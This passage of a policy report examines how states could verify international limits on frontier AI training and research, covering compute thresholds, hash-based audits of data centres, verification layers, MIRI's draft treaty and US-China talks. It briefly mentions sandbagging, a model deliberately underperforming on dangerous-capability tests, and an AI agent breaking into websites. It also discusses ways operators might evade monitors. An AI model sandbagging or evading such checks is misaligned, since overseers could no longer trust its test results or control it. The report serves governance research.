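An AI agreement could try to change those conditions by offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families and by paying rewards, as Scher (2026) suggests in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards may work well for employees of private companies in open societies, but people whose relatives are within reach of a hostile security service need asylum more than money.

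### A target that shrinks

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computation. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that requires 100,000 H100 chips today would require about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. Satellites that could find the facility needed today would probably miss the one needed in four years.

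Each year's new chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the previous year's, so a facility's power use can fall even faster than its computing capacity. A hidden project would benefit only if it could still get new chips.

The threshold therefore has to fall over time to keep the same models out of reach, and as it falls, more sites come under suspicion. Governments that care only about staying ahead of rivals have less to worry about, because the better methods also help whoever has the most chips. But governments that fear what a model of a certain ability could do cannot rely on that advantage.

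Developers can also divide a training run among several sites. A government that needed 100,000 chips might put 5,000 in each of 20 data centres, and Scher and Thiergart think it could tolerate some loss of efficiency. MIRI found a related gap in its draft treaty. The draft already forbade joining many small, unregistered groups of chips into one training network, but each group could stay below the registration limit, and its owner could deny any connection to the rest. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes a limit on each group's memory as well as its speed. It estimates that this would nearly double the cost of evasion and require five times as many sites.

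MIRI considers such a network highly unlikely to stay secret, because it would need tens of thousands of sites and technicians would have to visit each one. This is a good argument that very large networks would be discovered, but the Soviet example is a reason not to treat it as proof. The cost estimate comes from a simulation that extends published experiments to untested scales.

### Checking limits on research

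If better methods keep shrinking the facility that monitors must find, governments may want to restrict the research behind those methods, as MIRI's draft treaty would. At the current rate, the computation needed for the same result falls by a factor of ten in about two years. If the rate of progress is proportional to research effort, which is a simplification, cutting that effort to a tenth would lengthen this to about 21 years. Scher expects a ban to reduce frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

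Outsiders would find this research much harder to detect than large training runs. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those methods with the equivalent of fewer than 8 H100s, and he knows of no technique that could reliably find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers on a secret project would eventually want more chips to test their results, which would make the project easier to detect.

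Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking that nobody is doing forbidden research.

| Aimed at | Mechanisms | Examples | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Someone has to have a lead |
| Declared companies and researchers | 12 | Resident auditors, software that reviews code, registration of research plans | Work done elsewhere |
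| Declared chips | 5 | Checks of training runs for new methods | Undeclared chips |
| The spread of models and knowledge | 3 | Keeping AI systems that can do research out of violators' hands | Anything that has already leaked |

He notes that five of the 28 methods would prevent violations or encourage compliance rather than gather evidence, so they are not verification in the usual sense. Several others, such as lie detectors, are unreliable. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence to be the most effective against secret projects.

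Checking declared training runs for new methods could also catch some hidden research. A team might invent a better method on a few undeclared chips, but it would need a large data centre to get the full benefit, and inspectors would already be monitoring most of those under the agreement. If the team trains a model in a monitored data centre, reviewers may notice code that uses an unpublished method. They would not get that chance if the team could use a large hidden data centre instead.

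Monitors could also watch AI researchers. Scher puts the number who matter to frontier AI in the tens of thousands, although estimates range from thousands to tens of millions depending on whom they include. Governments would have to interview these researchers, inspect their work devices and perhaps review their papers before publication. Scher warns that a government could use the same powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He also leaves open which research to ban, and that would be difficult to negotiate. The Biological Weapons Convention faces a similar difficulty, because the same experiment can be lawful or unlawful depending on its purpose.

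Watching people will be less useful if AI systems take over the research. A project that needed only chips would have few employees who could defect or be interviewed, and the models are easy to copy. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest part of verifying research limits.

### Chips, plutonium and germs

Optimists often compare chips to the uranium and plutonium in nuclear weapons. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the idea behind the comparison, that governments could control most of the risk by tracking one scarce resource. Chips are like plutonium in that they are very hard to make and do not multiply the way bacteria do. But a bomb will always need several kilograms of plutonium, while the number of chips needed for a dangerous model may keep falling. Plutonium also leaves traces that inspectors can collect from a wall years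 later, while chips moved out of a building leave nothing comparable.

Iran's nuclear programme offers a more encouraging precedent. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how an Iranian opposition group exposed secret work in 2002, after which IAEA inspectors found that Iran had broken its obligations. The group's inside knowledge was useful because Iran had not yet built a bomb. A hidden AI facility with 10,000 H100s, however, could finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations in a month. Monitors would have longer if the government first had to build a large data centre, which usually takes 18 to 30 months, but they would get no such warning if it put the chips in an existing building.

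Late discovery is also less useful with AI, because a trained model is a file that can be copied. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that if other states find a forbidden training run after the developer has copied the model, they learn about it too late to prevent it. Other states can still count missiles after discovering them and demand to see them destroyed, but copies of a model, like frozen vials of bacteria, are harder to account for.

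The Soviet biological programme is a poor guide to the largest AI projects but a better guide to small ones. Satellite photographs of its buildings did not show what people did inside, and it would be just as hard to tell from above whether a data centre runs AI or stores bank records. Monitors can count chips, as they counted growth medium in Iraq, but foreign sellers' invoices would be less useful against a country that makes its own chips.

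Optimists can reasonably argue that an agreement doesn't have to catch every violation. If the threshold is high and monitoring starts early, a violator would need a very large hidden facility, and other governments would have chances to find it through its chip supply, its power use and the people involved. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford, deliberately uses pessimistic assumptions and still concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years with a serious effort. That conclusion depends on installing new equipment in declared data centres, so it is stronger evidence about known sites than about hidden ones.

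Daley is a sceptic, although he supports limited monitoring. He places computing between missile silos and fermenters because a large cluster is a visible industrial site but may do commercial, scientific and military work on the same chips. He also regards compute thresholds as temporary. Better methods could let a developer produce a dangerous model without exceeding the limit, and some models become more capable when they compute for longer before answering, which requires no new training run that monitors could detect. He therefore suggests a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs to reduce the risk of surprise but would not cap what their models can do. A country that expected a decisive advantage from being first would still have little reason to accept such an agreement.

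He also expects opponents of any agreement to treat every imaginable way of hiding chips as proof that verification is impossible, much as opponents of a complete test ban used decoupling, in which a bomb is exploded in a large cavity. Decoupling was a real problem, but people could argue for years about how practical it was. Experiments could narrow the equivalent dispute about AI. Wasil and colleagues propose exercises in which one team plans a violation and another works out how to detect it. Daley would have a jointly trusted panel run the sensitive experiments and publish its conclusions and margins of error, but keep the methods secret so that violators could not use them as a guide.

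## Checking declared AI computing without exposing secrets

Inspectors know where a declared data centre is, but they still have to find out what its chips are calculating. They cannot tell by looking, because a chip training a forbidden model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. Copying everything on the chips would show what they are doing, but it would also expose the operator's most valuable secrets, including the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The operator may also want to protect its training data, its code and its customers' messages.

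Researchers have proposed a technical version of managed access, the rules that let the host of a chemical weapons inspection cover a secret aircraft and still show that no shells are underneath. In a data centre, a computer that both sides trust would examine the secret data, and the inspectors would learn only whether the data match the operator's declaration. According to an article in Lawfare, cryptographers have worked on the underlying methods for decades. These methods let one side prove that it ran an agreed program on the right data without revealing the data.

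### One check, step by step

Suppose two states agree that their large data centres may run only models that have passed certain safety tests. An operator declares that it is running one approved model, and an auditor from the other state wants to confirm this. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device for such checks, and *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how similar devices could fit into a complete system. A check would go roughly like this:

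1. The operator commits to its model. It calculates a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer derives from a file, and gives it to the auditor. Changing a single character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file.
2. Network taps, which copy the signals in a cable, record the traffic. They hash every question that enters the data centre and every answer that leaves it. The auditor receives the hashes, and the operator keeps the originals.
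3. The auditor picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator sends the matching questions and answers, along with the model, to a secured cluster. This is a small group of computers that both sides have inspected and that has no connection to the outside. The cluster hashes the files again to confirm that the operator has not altered them.
5. The cluster runs the model on the sampled questions and compares the results with the recorded answers. The auditor learns only whether they match.

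The operator has to commit to hashes of its records before it knows which records the auditor will choose. Staff at a chemical plant can clean the drains in the hours before inspectors arrive, but if the operator edits a record after committing, the record's hash will no longer match the one it committed to.

If a share p of the records is false and the auditor checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

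1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that an auditor who makes 3,200 checks has a 96 per cent chance of exposing an operator that has falsified one record in a thousand. The auditor needs about as many checks for billions of records as for millions. But if only one record in 10,000 is false, the auditor needs about 30,000 checks for a 95 per cent chance of catching one.

### What the taps miss

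An operator could also keep a forbidden calculation out of the records. The proposed taps cover only the cables between the data centre and the outside world, so they would miss a secret training run that sent nothing outside. Cankaya and colleagues aim instead to stop the operator from getting the results out. To catch the run itself, inspectors could draw up a balance, as they do for plutonium, comparing the computing the chips did with the computing the operator declared.

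Suppose power meters suggest that 10,000 H100 chips ran at 90 per cent of capacity, but the declared work accounts for only 65 per cent. The gap is equivalent to 2,500 chips, which could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days. Even a 2 per cent measurement error could hide the work of 200 chips, which could complete the same run in about five months.

Smuggling out a finished model would be slow if the operator had to hide it in ordinary traffic. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each would take about 32 years to leave at one kilobyte a second, but only 12 days at one megabyte a second. The proposed device therefore limits hidden communication as much as it can, such as by overwriting parts of each message's address label that could carry a secret code and by changing the timing of messages. These precautions do much less to stop research results from getting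 out, because a page of code describing a better training method could leave in a few seconds even at the slower rate. The operator could also carry data out on a disk, so somebody has to guard the building.

Neither state would trust a monitoring device that the other had built. Cankaya and colleagues address this with optical splitters, simple parts that divide the light in a cable between two fibres. The operator receives a copy of everything the device sends to the auditor and can confirm that the device sends only hashes. The device also needs random numbers that neither side can control. In a standard method for producing them, each side picks a secret number and sends the other a hash of it. Both sides then reveal their numbers and combine them.

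Re-running an AI calculation can give slightly different results, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The secured cluster therefore has to tolerate small mismatches, and a dishonest operator could hide information in them. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might one day replace the re-run. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats them as a second choice until they mature.

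Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts. That is a modest sum for a government, but a demonstration would not show that the device could withstand attacks by a foreign intelligence service.

### Six layers of verification

Network taps are one of six verification layers in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker and colleagues. The paper draws on published research and 18 interviews with experts, and it covers only computing that uses thousands of AI chips for several months.

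| Layer | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip features | Chips keep records of their own activity for confidential analysis | Some security features are common, but their use for verification needs research | States may distrust the chip maker, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare them with the declared work | Needs research; some versions would fit existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
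| Analogue sensors | Meters estimate total computing from signs such as power use, and a secured cluster re-runs samples | Needs research; would fit existing chips | Operators might design data and code to fool the re-run |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Usable now | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Usable now | Staff may lie successfully |
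| Intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Usable now, without the other side's consent | Other states may be unable to check the evidence |

Baker and colleagues say that each layer, once complete, could verify compliance on its own. But they warn that operators will probably be able to get round the three technical layers until there is much more research and testing. The layers that governments could use today all depend on people, as the exposure of the Soviet biological programme did.

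They also call the six layers "largely independent", but some could fail together. A state that frightens its staff into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews, and a flaw in the secured cluster could spoil the analysis for more than one technical layer. If each layer had a 50 per cent chance of revealing a violation, six fully independent layers would together reveal it 98 per cent of the time. That would fall to 75 per cent if the three technical layers always failed together and so did the three that depend on people.

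### The Oxford estimate

The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, *Verification for International AI Governance*, covers smaller sites too, because it starts from four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers will be able to split large training runs among distant data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Better methods may rapidly increase what a given amount of computing can achieve.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
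- Treaties may have to regulate even that secret work in detail.

Harack and colleagues then judge which kinds of agreement states could verify now, and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Verifiable now? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks, or transferring chips | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
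| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Their claim that states could verify many AI agreements today therefore applies mainly to agreements to share or pool something. It does not cover limits on training, which would need narrow-purpose monitoring equipment in the data centres and a separate data centre, which both sides had checked, to run the confidential analysis.

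The estimate of a few years depends on serious effort, so it is not a forecast. It also concerns technology that nobody has yet operated on this scale. Baker and colleagues similarly conclude that states could "eventually" verify such rules, but the two reports are not fully independent, because Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, is an author of both.

The Oxford report advises states to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which needs no new technology. Inspectors at a commercial data centre in an industrial park would learn little about the armed forces. Similarly, a missile factory that stands alone is easier to open to inspectors than one that shares a base with a command post.

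### MIRI's draft treaty

The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI would take effect without better monitoring. A coalition led by the United States and China would apply the treaty's limits on AI training and research, but people could keep using today's safe AI systems. Inspectors would therefore have to tell training from ordinary use, often in the same data centre.

The draft would put every registered group of chips under continuous monitoring. Depending on the site, the monitoring could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, meters for power and network traffic, and re-runs of declared work at a facility belonging to the treaty's organisation. If these methods did not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

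Switching chips off solves the technical problem, but it could shut down a large part of the industry. Under a strict reading of the draft, that could happen on the day it took effect if Harack and colleagues are right that nobody can yet verify rules on computing in data centres. This prospect would give owners a strong reason to invest in monitoring, but also give governments a strong reason not to sign.

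The organisation could keep more chips running by slowing the connections between them. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange results, while a small group can answer a customer's question on its own. Scher and Thiergart earlier explored using outside network equipment to enforce such limits. Slow connections would work less well against training methods in which a model spends most of its time producing answers and learning from them, because producing answers resembles ordinary use.

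The draft also lets states demand challenge inspections of suspected violations. The host would have to give access within 24 hours, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host keep inspectors out of an undeclared site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. In a day, a host probably couldn't remove thousands of chips and their cooling equipment unnoticed, but it could easily erase the records of what the chips were doing. A challenge inspection would therefore be better at showing that a secret data centre exists than at showing what it was for. Showing that it exists would be enough to establish a violation under MIRI's draft, which forbids keeping a large group of chips unregistered.

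### Chip makers, spies and the wrong rules

All the technical layers depend on hardware, and states may distrust whoever made it. A manufacturer could add a hidden circuit that makes a chip report false records, or alter the chip's material in ways that an ordinary inspection would miss. A software update can't repair such a flaw once the chip is in use. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent.

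Their tap does not need a processor that both sides trust, but the secured cluster that re-runs the work does. This is easier to provide, because the states could build one small cluster from chips bought at random or examined together, instead of examining every chip in every data centre. However, a hidden circuit in that cluster could still let forbidden work pass the check or leak the secrets the system is meant to protect.

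Espionage is a greater danger here than in an ordinary inspection, because a compromised tap could copy every customer's message, far more than a human visitor could remember. Governments have reason to worry, since American intelligence reportedly used the weapons inspections in Iraq for its own purposes. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides thoroughly examine the taps and sensors, and that the system exempt small computing projects.

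Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could concentrate power. Some chip features could report a violation and stop the chip from working. Whoever controlled those features could threaten a rival's hospitals, banks and army along with its AI laboratories. They would therefore require several parties to approve any such action. That protects each state against a rival acting alone, but it lets a violator's allies delay enforcement, as they can in the UN Security Council.

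Even perfect verification would be of little use if states had agreed on the wrong rule, such as a compute threshold that a dangerous model could stay below. Baker and colleagues leave the choice of rules to separate research. Scher and Thiergart say an ideal agreement might require international approval of a safety case, a developer's argument that its system is safe enough. They used limits on computing instead because AI safety was too poorly understood for anyone to specify what such a case should contain.

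Rules based on tests have a similar weakness, because a model may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Harack and colleagues call this sandbagging and list it as an open problem. A secured cluster could confirm that the operator ran the agreed test on the right model, but not that the result showed what the model could do.

Uncertainty about the rules also delays the engineering. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a post by developers of verification tools, explains that some tools can check several kinds of claim and others only one. The developers want companies and governments to say which claims they most need to check. But governments may hesitate to choose a rule before they know whether anyone can verify it.

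### What Washington and Beijing have accepted

The United States and China have so far agreed to much less than these proposals would require. China announced a dialogue on AI as a formal result of the presidents' May 2026 summit in Beijing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* later noted that the United States had issued no matching statement. The two governments held the first session in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

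After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, both governments published almost the same text. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two versions, which promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The American version calls the technology "super intelligence", the term President Trump prefers. Inspectors have nothing to check because these commitments don't limit any model or training run.

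The incident channel resembles a declaration because each government would report its own side's accidents. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, who expects one trigger for an alert to be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. An alert could stop the other government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Triolo adds that both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

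The channel would do little to reveal deliberate violations, since a government breaking an agreement would not report itself. It would work better as a confidence-building measure, which is how Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, describes the possible value of the whole dialogue.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese account was more general. The state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*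 (2026), reported that Xi had urged the two countries to ensure that AI remains under human control.

The idea has a precedent in Xi and President Biden's November 2024 agreement that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers many more operations and is vaguer as a result. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

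Monitoring would be very difficult even if both governments wanted it. A record might show that an officer pressed a button, but not whether the officer considered the decision or simply accepted the computer's advice. To check the record, inspectors would need access to military command systems, which a state would be extremely reluctant to show a rival. The presidents' most specific promise is therefore in an area close to AI-enabled weapons, where Harack and colleagues expect verification to remain limited even after five years of work.

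Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The next session is on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Comparing test methods would help prepare for an agreement, because the two governments cannot check compliance with a rule about tests until each knows what the other counts as a pass.

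IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures. It notes that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) suggests that verification may suit joint research because rivals could work on it without sharing their most sensitive knowledge.

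American and Chinese researchers have also begun to write about verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) discusses three complementary approaches. Oversight-based verification relies broadly on institutions and people, such as auditors who examine a developer's work. Proof-based verification gives outsiders technical evidence that a claim is true, and infrastructure-based verification uses chips, data centres and the equipment around them. Shih and colleagues say the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Their paper shows that experts from both countries can agree on a list of options, but it does not commit either government to any of them.

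Official attitudes are less encouraging. At the Shenzhen meetings, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Three days before the summit, his administration had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese users rent in foreign data centres. These restrictions give Chinese officials another reason to suspect that American monitoring equipment would be used to enforce American export controls.

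Both governments might accept a rule on testing before release more easily than a limit on training. Gilad Abiri, writing on the Chinese news site Caixin on 24 November, proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Verification could then start by checking only that the model a company runs for its customers is the one that passed the test. The company would give the auditor a hash of the tested model's weights, and a secured cluster would check a sample of the answers customers had received.
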